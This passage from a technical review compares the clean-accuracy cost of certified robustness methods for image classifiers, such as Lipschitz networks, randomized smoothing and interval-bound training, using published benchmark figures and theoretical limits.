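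These certificates also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program. They arise because the program computes exactly but the network it certifies runs with rounding. Someone who controls the weights can exploit this to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray fixes this by adding a separate bound on how far rounding can move the scores. The certified radius can also be too large if L is underestimated. Brau and colleagues point out that a common algorithm for measuring how far a layer stretches vectors approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early makes L too small.

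### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing leaves the network's layers alone and relies on the majority vote over noisy copies of an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that with Gaussian noise this vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of:

> R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each colour value, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the centre of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Researchers usually assume the worst case, in which the runner-up gets all the remaining probability. Then p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

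Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 84% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat". The certified radius is 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. If the share were 97.7%, the radius would be 1.0.

When an attacker shifts the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. In the proof's worst case, the boundary of the "cat" region is flat and perpendicular to the shift. If 84% of the cloud is inside the region, that boundary is one standard deviation, here 0.5, from the cloud's centre. A shift of 0.25 reduces the "cat" share to 69%, and a shift of 0.5 reduces it to half. No other boundary lets the share fall faster, so the proof works for any classifier, including transformers. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger radius can be proved from the vote probabilities alone.

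In practice, researchers estimate p_A from a finite sample, so they use a cautious lower estimate. The correction is usually small. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives an example with 100,000 noisy copies and σ = 1, in which 80% of the copies receive the same label and the certified radius is 0.828 instead of 0.842. But sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies in a sample agree, researchers can conclude only that p_A is above about 99.93%, at the usual error rate of one in a thousand. This limits R to about 3.2σ, or 1.6 when σ = 0.5.

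Larger radii therefore need more noise, which obscures the image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves each colour value by a large part of the full range. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528 such values, so this noise moves the image a total distance of about 194 to certify a radius near 1. In the 2019 experiments of Cohen and colleagues, clean accuracy on ImageNet was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. Certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5 for the σ = 0.25 classifier and 37% at radius 1.0 for the σ = 0.5 classifier. An attacker with radius 1.0 could change a single pixel by the full 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

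Randomized smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz constraint. Brau and colleagues show that applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of each class gives a value that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the underlying network. That network can be arbitrarily steep, and the loss of accuracy comes from having to recognise objects through the noise. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) show that certified accuracy drops sharply for networks trained only on clean images, because they handle noise badly. They add that training on noisy images takes more computation and can lower clean accuracy.

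### Removing the noise first

A denoiser makes this special training unnecessary. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman and colleagues trained a network to remove the noise and placed it in front of an existing classifier. The proof still holds because it applies to the denoiser and classifier together as one classifier.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replace the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to reconstruct pictures from noisy versions. They find the stage of the model's noise schedule that matches σ, rescale the noisy image to suit it, and use the model to estimate the clean picture in a single step. An off-the-shelf classifier then labels the result, and the usual vote follows. Running the model through all its steps produces sharper pictures but lower accuracy. Carlini and colleagues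 suggest that the extra steps only destroy information about the original, which the model then fills in with details of its own.

Their ImageNet classifier labels 88.6% of images correctly without smoothing. The table shows how far each smoothed system's clean accuracy falls below that figure. It also includes results from *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same classifier but gives the generator a series of noisy views of the original image. Together, these views reveal no more than one noisy copy would.

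| Noise σ | System | Images tested | Clean (%) | Price in points | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 82.8 | 5.8 | 71.1 at radius 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 77.1 | 11.5 | 54.3 at radius 1.0 |
| 1.0 | Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 60.0 | 28.6 | 29.5 at radius 2.0 |
| 1.0 | Shpilevskiy and colleagues | 250 | 70.0 | 18.6 | 61.2 at radius 0 |
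| 1.5 | Shpilevskiy and colleagues | 250 | 60.0 | 28.6 | 44.8 at radius 0 |
| 2.0 | Shpilevskiy and colleagues | 250 | 48.0 | 40.6 | 31.2 at radius 0 |

When Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested the older method on their own 250 images, they measured 69.6%, almost the same as their newer method, so the two rows at σ = 1.0 do not show that the newer method saves ten points. The standard error with 250 images is about 3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 60.0% and 69.6%. The loss in accuracy at this noise level is between 19 and 29 points.

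The denoiser also makes mistakes, and a classifier can learn to tolerate them. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for the noise that produced the most misleading denoised images and fine-tuned a classifier on the results. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, this gave 79% clean accuracy, with 74% certified at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0, compared with 76%, 68% and 59% after fine-tuning on ordinary random noise. Their certified figures are the highest here, but they come from only 100 images, so the improvement at radius 1.0 amounts to five images. Their classifier is also smaller than the one in the table, so subtracting 79% from 88.6% would mix the effect of smoothing with that of changing the classifier. At radius 1.5 their certified accuracy is 56%, close to the 53.0% that Zhang, Chen and colleagues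 (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, had already achieved with a different addition to diffusion denoising. Carlini and colleagues had reached 38.1% at that radius.

No single σ works well at every radius. When Sun and colleagues ran the off-the-shelf system on ImageNet, σ = 0.5 certified 52.4% of images at radius 1.0 and none at 2.0, while σ = 1.0 certified 37.4% at radius 1.0 and 24.0% at 2.0. Their own method trains a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image, and limits the certificate to the radius within which that choice is also certified. With a fine-tuned classifier, it certifies 48.0% at radius 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. This is a compromise, since the fixed σ = 0.5 does slightly better at every radius tested up to 1.5 and the fixed σ = 1.0 does better at 2.0.

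### Comparing the methods at the same radius

Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing can be compared directly on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 1. LipNeXt, a Lipschitz network, reaches 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, while the diffusion-denoised smoothing system of Carlini and colleagues reaches 77.1% and 54.3%. Some of that lead comes from using models pretrained on additional images. But the 2019 smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues, which used no extra data, also beat LipNeXt, with 57% and 37%. LipNeXt's certificate is deterministic, though, and takes one run of the network, whereas smoothing takes 10,000 or more.

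The two methods are tested at different radii on CIFAR-10, but some comparisons are possible because a certificate at one radius also holds at every smaller one. The larger LipNeXt has 43.3% certified accuracy at radius 108/255 (about 0.42), so it can have at most 43.3% at 0.5. Carlini and colleagues list an ensemble of smoothed classifiers by Horváth and colleagues, trained without extra data, that has 60.4% certified accuracy at 0.5, but its clean accuracy is 76.8%, against LipNeXt's 85.0%. At radius 0.25, the ensemble has 83.4% clean and 70.6% certified accuracy. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at that radius is between 58.8% and 73.2%, so either model could have the higher certified accuracy.

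An ℓ2 certificate from smoothing can also cover the ℓ∞ specification used for interval-trained networks. On CIFAR-10, every variant that the ℓ∞ specification at 2/255 allows lies within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.43, so an ℓ2 certificate at radius 0.5 covers all of them and more. After fine-tuning, the diffusion-denoised classifier of Carlini and colleagues reached 91.2% clean accuracy and 65.5% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 81.59% and 64.43% for the distilled CC-Dist network at 2/255. Smoothing thus provides a probabilistic version of the same guarantee with almost 10 points more clean accuracy, again with the help of a classifier pretrained on extra data. The certified accuracies are too close to rank, especially since Sun and colleagues measured 57.02% at radius 0.5 for the version without fine-tuning, for which Carlini and colleagues had reported 63.0%.

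At 8/255 the advantage reverses. Covering that specification takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and at 1.75 the best smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier that Sun and colleagues report in their main comparison certifies 8.83% of images. Interval-based training certifies about 35%. The required ℓ2 radius also grows with image size. On a full-size ImageNet photograph, a change of 1/255 in every value is an ℓ2 distance of 1.52.

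## Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

A certified network is robust to small changes in its input, and this robustness can be proved. Requiring either robustness or a proof of it might reduce accuracy. A weak verifier might also reduce accuracy, because training has to simplify the network until the verifier can handle it. If most of the loss comes from robustness itself, better proof methods will not recover that part.

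### Splitting the loss

Adversarial training is an intermediate case, since its networks are robust in tests but hard to verify. The table compares four networks from the benchmark of Mao and colleagues. Each row shows how many points of clean accuracy are lost when one training method replaces another. In the last row, plain IBP replaces MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP networks need a complete verifier at small radii, while interval arithmetic alone can mostly certify plain IBP networks.

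| Change of training method | What the change adds | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to adversarial | Robustness in tests | 2.60 | 12.56 | 1.18 |
| Adversarial to MTL-IBP | Provability | 9.85 | 24.43 | 10.81 |
| MTL-IBP to IBP | Provability with a crude verifier | 11.33 | 5.77 | 9.20 |

At a perturbation radius of 8/255, MTL-IBP is 37 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training. Making the model robust accounts for about a third of that loss, and making the robustness provable accounts for the rest. Robustness accounts for only a fifth of the loss at 2/255 and a tenth on TinyImageNet.

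A perfect verifier would only slightly improve the results for MTL-IBP networks that are already trained. Their accuracy under attack exceeds their certified accuracy by 3.28 points at 2/255 and 0.61 points at 8/255, so certified accuracy could rise by at most that much, and clean accuracy would not change. The last row of the table suggests that the verifier's weakness matters far more during training.

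The split describes these particular networks and does not isolate causes. Measuring the accuracy lost to provability alone would require two equally robust networks. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network and the MTL-IBP network are nearly that, with 35.93% and 36.02% accuracy under attack. At 2/255, their accuracy under attack is 72.41% and 67.69%, so the MTL-IBP network is less robust as well as less accurate on clean inputs. Adversarial training at a smaller radius would probably give up some of that extra robustness for higher clean accuracy, in which case provability lowers clean accuracy by more than 9.85 points at equal robustness.

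Even the close match at 8/255 depends on the choice of adversarial training method. EDAC, a newer method in the same benchmark, reaches 78.95% clean accuracy and 42.48% accuracy under attack. Its accuracy under attack is 6.5 points higher than that of the network in the table, with no loss of clean accuracy.

The adversarially trained networks have near-zero certified accuracy because the verifier reaches its time limit, which is not evidence that they are fragile. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A linear classifier, for example, is easy to certify but may have tiny margins.

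### Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that robustness can itself be at odds with accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an informal version of this kind of theorem. For some distributions of data, a classifier can reach high accuracy by combining many weakly informative features, but every robust classifier has to ignore them and is therefore less accurate.

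Suppose each example belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the class 90% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the class plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature predicts the class barely better than a coin toss. But averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

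An attacker who may change every value by 0.06 can turn the 0.03 into −0.03 in every weak feature, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same change hardly affects the strong feature, so a classifier that is robust at this radius must rely on the strong feature and is right only 90% of the time.

This limit applies to every robust classifier, certified or not, but only for data of this kind and a radius large enough to outweigh the weak features. If the attacker could change each value by only 0.01, the average would still have the right sign 97.7% of the time. The theorem also doesn't establish how closely photographs resemble the example. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training loses 2.6 points of accuracy at a radius of 2/255 and 12.6 at 8/255. This pattern is consistent with some useful features being faint, but a harder training problem could also produce it.

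Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to calculate an upper limit on certified robust accuracy for real data. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve. It is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class, such as a photograph of an animal's back that could show either a cat or a dog. Robustness can raise the minimum error further, because a robust classifier has to give the same label to every input in a neighbourhood, even if some belong to another class.

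Zhang and Sun model this by spreading each class's probability evenly over the neighbourhoods of its examples, which makes the classes overlap more. They then count an input as a failure if it is near a class boundary or if its true label is not the most probable one. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, this gives a ceiling of 67.49% on certified accuracy, just above the roughly 65% that the best methods reach. On an artificial two-dimensional data set with a known distribution, their certified network reached 84.24%, against a ceiling of 85.72%.

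Calculating the CIFAR-10 figure requires the probability of every possible image in each class. Zhang and Sun estimated these probabilities with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each known image and adds up the bumps. CIFAR-10 has only 6,000 images per class in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so the estimated overlap between classes must depend heavily on how wide the bumps are.

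Zhang and Sun's formula also seems stricter than the usual definition of certified accuracy. Suppose one class is concentrated at 0 on a line, another is at 2.5, and the radius is 1. A boundary at 1.25 makes both classes fully robust, so the true ceiling is 100%. The formula first spreads the classes over the ranges −1 to 1 and 1.5 to 3.5. It then spreads them again, over −2 to 2 and 0.5 to 4.5, to find the inputs near a boundary. These wider ranges overlap between 0.5 and 2, where a quarter of the probability from the first spreading lies, so the formula gives a ceiling of 75%.

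Some evidence suggests that 67.49% is also too low. At the same radius, the adversarially trained network of Mao and colleagues withstands strong attacks on 72.41% of the test photographs. If no classifier can exceed 67.49%, those attacks must have missed a harmful change for nearly 500 of the 10,000 photographs. That is possible, and a verifier with enough time could determine whether it happened.

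A weaker guarantee has a higher ceiling on accuracy. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) lets the classifier change its answer on a small share of each neighbourhood, and the ceiling rises as that share grows. This guarantee might suit random disturbances such as camera noise, but an attacker would look for the inputs it leaves out.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

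Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that the classes in real image data are well separated. If images from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, their neighbourhoods of radius ε cannot overlap, and a classifier can label every neighbourhood correctly. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier then exists, so any loss of accuracy must come from training or from requiring a proof.

Zhang and Sun reply that human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. But that disagreement is about what a single photograph shows, while Yang and colleagues' argument is about the distance between photographs. Ambiguous images also limit the accuracy of ordinary networks, yet the ordinary network in Mao and colleagues' benchmark still labels 91% of the test set correctly.

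The separation argument has its own weakness, because researchers can measure distances only within a finite collection of photographs. Even a large collection is sparse in 3,072 dimensions, so wide gaps between its photographs do not guarantee wide gaps between all the photographs someone might take. Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not be able to find it from the available examples.

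De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, avoided the first problem by using artificial data with a known separation. The two classes lay on concentric spheres in ten dimensions, with radii 20 units apart. An attacker could move a point by up to 5 units, so the neighbourhoods of the two classes never met and a perfect robust classifier existed. Yet the error rate with certified training was up to 25 percentage points higher than with adversarial training on clean inputs, and up to 45 points higher under attack.

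Bringing the spheres closer together widened the gap between the two training methods, and so did increasing the radius. De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that both changes leave more neurons unstable, which loosens the bounds that certified training relies on.

These experiments used a small network and an older training method based on linear relaxations, so the gap may be a different size with current methods. But they show that separation between classes is not enough to make certified training accurate. On CIFAR-10 photographs, De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that certified training had an error rate up to 25 percentage points higher than adversarial training on clean images and up to 15 points higher under attack. The main exception was MNIST with ℓ∞ changes, where the best certified network was slightly more robust than the adversarially trained one.

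### Does a proof have to cost extra?

Overlapping classes and fragile features limit the accuracy of every robust classifier, but in principle, requiring a proof of robustness need not lower it further. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved that for any continuous function, there is a ReLU network that approximates it as closely as one likes and has nearly exact interval bounds. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended this result to most common activation functions. They concluded that whenever a robust classifier exists, there is a neural network that gives the same classifications and can be proved robust with interval arithmetic.

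So a certified network need not be less accurate than a robust one, even with the crudest proof method. But the networks in these proofs can be exponentially large. Wang and colleagues also showed that no efficient method can construct such networks in general, even from a network that is already robust, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out efficient methods for photographs, but it gives a reason why the networks might be hard to find.

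The other known limits each apply to a particular way of proving robustness.

#### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic fails when the neighbourhoods of different classes touch. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, where −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 to the other. The following network separates them:

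> f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

This equals 1 − |x|, which is positive between −1 and 1 and negative beyond them, so each of the three points is robust at every radius below 1. But for inputs between −a and a, each ReLU lies between 0 and a, so intervals give a lowest possible output of 1 − 2a, when the true lowest output is 1 − a. The interval bound is positive only when a is below ½, so intervals can't be used to prove that 0 is robust at larger radii.

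Mirman and colleagues proved that interval bounds cannot certify a ReLU network of any size at every radius below 1. Such a network would have to output exactly 0 at −1 and at 1, where the classes meet. They showed that whenever a network gives two inputs the same output, the computed bounds for some interval strictly between those inputs include that output. The bounds for some interval inside the middle neighbourhood would therefore include 0, so they could not prove that the output is positive there.

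Mirman and colleagues' claim that this explains the low accuracy of certified networks seems too strong. Their theorem applies when the guarantee has to cover every radius up to half the distance between classes. If the radius stays any fixed amount below that, the approximation theorem of Baader, Mirman and Vechev provides a network that works. Networks with a single hidden layer are more limited and fail on nine alternating points even at half the full radius, but certified image classifiers have more layers.

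#### Convex relaxations

A convex relaxation, such as a linear relaxation, encloses the possible values inside a network in a shape without dents or holes. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that a convex relaxation that treats each neuron separately cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers.

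One such network is y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y are both between 0 and 1, the output cannot exceed 1. The tightest relaxation of a single ReLU bounds it from above with a straight line, which here rises from 0 at x − y = −1 to 1 at x − y = 1. When x and y are both 1, x − y is 0 and the line is at ½, so the relaxation allows an output of 1.5.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows with computer-checked proofs that treating many neurons together does not remove the problem. In one example, the first layers of a network can output the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (1, 1). A convex shape that contains two points also contains the line between them, so the relaxation has to allow (1, 1). The remaining layers compute |u − 1| + |v − 1| from each pair (u, v). The true lowest output is 1, but the relaxation allows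 0, the value at (1, 1).

A relaxation that spans several layers at once doesn't help either, unless it spans the entire network. The error of any relaxation that covers only a fixed part of a network's depth can be arbitrarily large, depending on the network.

Splitting the inputs into small enough pieces removes the error, and complete verifiers already split problems in a similar way. Certifying the network may therefore still be possible, even though the barrier rules out exact bounds from a single relaxation. Splitting takes time, however, since the exact problem is NP-hard.

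The barrier may still affect accuracy through training, which needs quick bounds and so cannot split every image into many pieces. Mao, Zhang and Vechev suggest training with relaxations that treat several neurons together. For any continuous function made of linear pieces, some network computes it in a form that such a relaxation can bound exactly, which is not true of relaxations that treat neurons separately. The proof does not give a practical way to find that network.

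#### Randomized smoothing

For randomized smoothing, the difficulty is the number of colour values in an image, d. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that noise that gives an ℓ∞ certificate for every possible underlying classifier must have a standard deviation at least proportional to ε√d in almost every colour value.

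For a CIFAR-10 photograph, √d is about 55, so a radius of 8/255 requires noise on the order of 440 brightness steps, when the full range is 255. The exact amount also depends on a constant and on how far the winning class leads the others. For a full-size ImageNet photograph, √d is about 388, and even a radius of 1/255 requires noise larger than the brightness range.

Using other kinds of noise helps little. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that Gaussian noise is already close to the best choice in how its certificates depend on the input dimension d. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) considers every smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise, and shows that none can certify a useful share of images at an ℓ∞ radius much above 1/√d, or at an ℓ2 radius that grows with d.

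A method that uses more information about the underlying classifier might escape this limit. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead adds the noise in a space with fewer dimensions, which eases the problem for ℓ2 certificates. Interval bounds need no noise, so this limit does not apply to them.

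## Which uncertified model should a certified one be compared with?

So far, the comparison model for interval-trained networks has been the same seven-layer network with ordinary or adversarial training. Someone who wanted an accurate classifier and didn't need a proof would use one of the much better networks available.

There are at least four reasonable comparison models, and each answers a different question:

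- The same architecture with ordinary training shows what certified training did to that particular network.
- The best network that anyone can train on the same data with similar computing power, whatever its architecture, shows what a developer with fixed resources gives up for a proof.
- The best model available, of any size and trained on any data, shows what a user gives up today by choosing a certified system.
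- An empirically robust network, which withstands attacks in tests but has no proof, shows what the proof costs someone who wanted robustness anyway.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured how much the choice of comparison model matters for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to withstand attacks. Nearly all of these models lack a proof of robustness, so the results show the accuracy lost to robustness, not to certification. The 98 CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. On ImageNet at 4/255, the average gaps were 8.5 and 17.9 points.

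The model with the largest gap on the CIFAR-10 list is a certified five-layer network. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, which is 54.77 points below the best ordinary model. The same-architecture average seems to exclude it. Bunzel found no matching architecture for two of the 98 models, and the largest gap among the rest is 15.76 points.

### CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet

The certified network in this example is CC-Dist, which has the highest clean accuracy of the interval-trained networks described earlier (81.59% and 55.18% on CIFAR-10, 43.86% on TinyImageNet).

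One option is to compare CC-Dist with an uncertified model that was trained on the same data but can have any architecture. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel lists 96.0% accuracy for WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer convolutional network. On TinyImageNet, *MSCViT* (2025) reports 72.11% for a small transformer designed for small datasets, apparently without pretraining. These models may have used more or less computing power than CC-Dist.

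The best available models start from large networks pretrained on other images. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% on CIFAR-10 for a seven-billion-parameter network with a single linear layer trained for the task. *Unleashing Foundation Vision Models* (2025) reports 94.21% on TinyImageNet for an adapted vision transformer.

| Comparison model | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | Price at 2/255 | Price at 8/255 | TinyImageNet clean (%) | Price at 1/255 |
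|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network, ordinary training | 91.27 | 9.7 | 36.1 | 47.96 | 4.1 |
| Same data, other architecture | 96.0 | 14.4 | 40.8 | 72.11 | 28.3 |
| Best available | 99.6 | 18.0 | 44.4 | 94.21 | 50.4 |
| Seven-layer network, adversarial training | 88.67 at 2/255, 78.71 at 8/255 | 7.1 | 23.5 | 46.78 | 2.9 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the measured accuracy loss from certification nearly doubles when the certified model is compared with the best available model instead of an ordinary seven-layer network. On TinyImageNet, the same change makes the loss twelve times as large. The seven-layer network misclassifies more than half of the TinyImageNet images even without certified training, so certified training has less accuracy to take away.

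The 50-point figure may be too high. *MSCViT* notes that TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so pretraining on ImageNet may have included some of the test photographs. The 28-point figure doesn't have this problem if the small transformer was trained from scratch.

### Is the small network part of the price?

The argument for counting the accuracy lost by using a smaller network is that this loss is as much a consequence of needing a proof as the accuracy lost in training. Mao and colleagues note that the computation required by the best verifiers grows exponentially with network size. A developer who needs a certificate therefore can't simply train a WideResNet and verify it afterwards.

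One objection is that the choice is partly a convention. Mao and colleagues used the seven-layer network to match recent literature, which makes methods easy to compare but doesn't rule out larger networks. The training recipe also accounts for some of the 4.7-point accuracy gap between the seven-layer network and the WideResNet. RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy, which is 1.2 points below Bunzel's figure for the same design. That difference is about a quarter of the gap.

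Size may not be the main restriction either. The transformer that beats the seven-layer network by 24 points on TinyImageNet is also small, but it relies on attention, which is hard to certify. Certified networks also don't always benefit from being larger. In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) trained 10-layer and 40-layer versions of LOT, a Lipschitz network, on CIFAR-10. The 40-layer version's certified accuracy was 0.6 points higher, and its clean accuracy was slightly lower.

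The restriction on network size should count towards the accuracy loss whenever the proof is the reason for it. If a camera's chip only has room for a small network anyway, the certified model should be compared with an uncertified one of the same architecture. In other cases it helps to report the parts of the loss separately, because a faster verifier might remove the size restriction without reducing the accuracy lost to certified training. For CC-Dist at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, 9.7 of the 18.0 points lost come from certified training, 4.7 from the architecture and its training recipe, and 3.6 from the scale and pretraining of the best model.

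### Lipschitz networks and smoothing on ImageNet

Comparing LipNeXt with an uncertified model of the same architecture makes little sense, because Hu and colleagues built the constraint into its layers. Removing the constraint would produce a different network, which few people would choose for ordinary training.

Other ordinary models are easy to find. *MAPS* (2026) lists the accuracy of standard networks trained only on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. For models that use additional images, *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% accuracy for a pretrained network with one linear layer trained on top, and Bunzel lists 91.0% for the 2022 model CoCa. Carlini and colleagues' diffusion-denoised smoothing system uses BEiT-large as its pretrained classifier.

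The table shows the accuracy gap between each ordinary model and three certified systems: LipNeXt trained for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (57.0% clean accuracy), LipNeXt trained for a radius of 1 (41.0%), and the smoothed system at σ = 0.5 (77.1%).

| Ordinary model | Training images | Clean (%) | LipNeXt, 36/255 | LipNeXt, radius 1 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet only | 56.52 | −0.5 | 15.5 | −20.6 |
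| ResNet-50 | ImageNet only | 76.13 | 19.1 | 35.1 | −1.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | ImageNet only | 84.06 | 27.1 | 43.1 | 7.0 |
| BEiT-large | Additional images | 88.6 | 31.6 | 47.6 | 11.5 |
| Xray-Visual | Additional images | 89.3 | 32.3 | 48.3 | 12.2 |
| CoCa | Additional images | 91.0 | 34.0 | 50.0 | 13.9 |

LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, is about as accurate as AlexNet, a 2012 network with 61 million. ConvNeXt-Base is probably its fairest comparison, since both models were trained on ImageNet alone. The accuracy gap between them is 27 points at the smaller radius, even though ConvNeXt-Base has less than a twentieth as many parameters. The gap would appear 8 points smaller if LipNeXt were compared with ResNet-50, but the ResNet-50 figure comes from its original training recipe, and Bunzel notes that an improved one exists.

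The gaps between certified and pretrained models reflect both the constraint and the pretrained models' additional training images. Hu and colleagues leave training on large collections of images and text to future work, so nobody knows how much of the 34-point gap between LipNeXt and CoCa would remain if LipNeXt had the same data.

For smoothing, the mismatch is reversed, because the certified system contains the pretrained model. The smoothed system is 11.5 points less accurate than the same BEiT-large classifier without the noise and denoiser. Its one-point advantage over ResNet-50 comes from BEiT-large's pretraining. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned smoothed classifier of Carlini and colleagues has 91.2% clean accuracy, which is 8.4 points below the pretrained DINOv3 network but only slightly below the ordinary seven-layer network.

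The denoiser is also a resource, because it is an image generator and an uncertified classifier could benefit from one too, for example by training on its images. A strict comparison would therefore give the uncertified classifier access to the same generator.

Smoothing has one advantage here because its users can adopt better classifiers as they appear. Its capability loss is only 2.4 points larger when measured against CoCa than against its own classifier.

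### When only the certified model gets synthetic images

Researchers can also enlarge a training set with images from a diffusion model. Altstidl and colleagues did this for four Lipschitz designs, with a generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. In each pass through the data, 70% of the images were synthetic. Their best networks reached 69.05% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 41.78% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, beating the previous best published results by 3.95 and 1.39 percentage points, respectively. The paper's introduction swaps these two gains, but its abstract and results both report them as given here.

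The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. The best network at 8/255, a SortNet, gained 5.28 points over the same network trained without synthetic images, but the latter was overfitting. A version with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training to reduce overfitting, reached 39.72% certified accuracy when trained on the real photographs alone. The gain over that version, the best alternative in the same study, was 2.06 points. The published record was higher still, and the gain over it was 1.39 points. Altstidl and colleagues warn that details such as the random seed can change certified accuracy by half a point to a point.

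Synthetic images often improve clean accuracy as well. They raised it from 76.62% to 81.42% for the 40-layer LOT network and from 85.0% to 88.2% for the LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters. A LipNeXt network twice as large reached 92.7% with synthetic images.

When the comparison model is the ordinary seven-layer network, which was trained only on the real photographs, the accuracy gap falls from 6.3 points to 3.1, and the larger LipNeXt is 1.4 points more accurate than the ordinary network. The gap changes because the certified networks had more training images, and the last one was also larger, while the comparison model stayed the same, not because the constraint reduces accuracy any less. Even the largest LipNeXt is 3.3 points less accurate than WideResNet-28-10, which was also trained without synthetic images.

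A failed experiment gives a rough idea of what ordinary networks would gain from synthetic images. Altstidl and colleagues also trained networks with MTL-IBP at 8/255. Without synthetic images, a longer training run gave 54.68% clean and 35.95% certified accuracy. With ten million synthetic images, clean accuracy rose to 95.09% and certified accuracy fell to zero. They conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data, but this seems premature. One would expect 95% clean accuracy from ordinary training, so the robust part of the loss had probably stopped having much effect, possibly because of a problem in the training setup.

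This network is still useful as an uncertified comparison model. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt trained with synthetic images is 6.9 points less accurate, almost the same as the 6.3-point gap when neither model had synthetic images. The estimate is crude because the architectures differ and the synthetic images may differ too, but it suggests that most of the apparent narrowing of the gap came from giving the images to only one model.

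Altstidl and colleagues recommend that benchmarks list results with and without generated data separately. Results for uncertified models need the same separation. A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 adds no new photographs, so one could reasonably allow its images in a same-data comparison, as long as both the certified and uncertified models may train on them.

### Comparing with a robust network that has no proof

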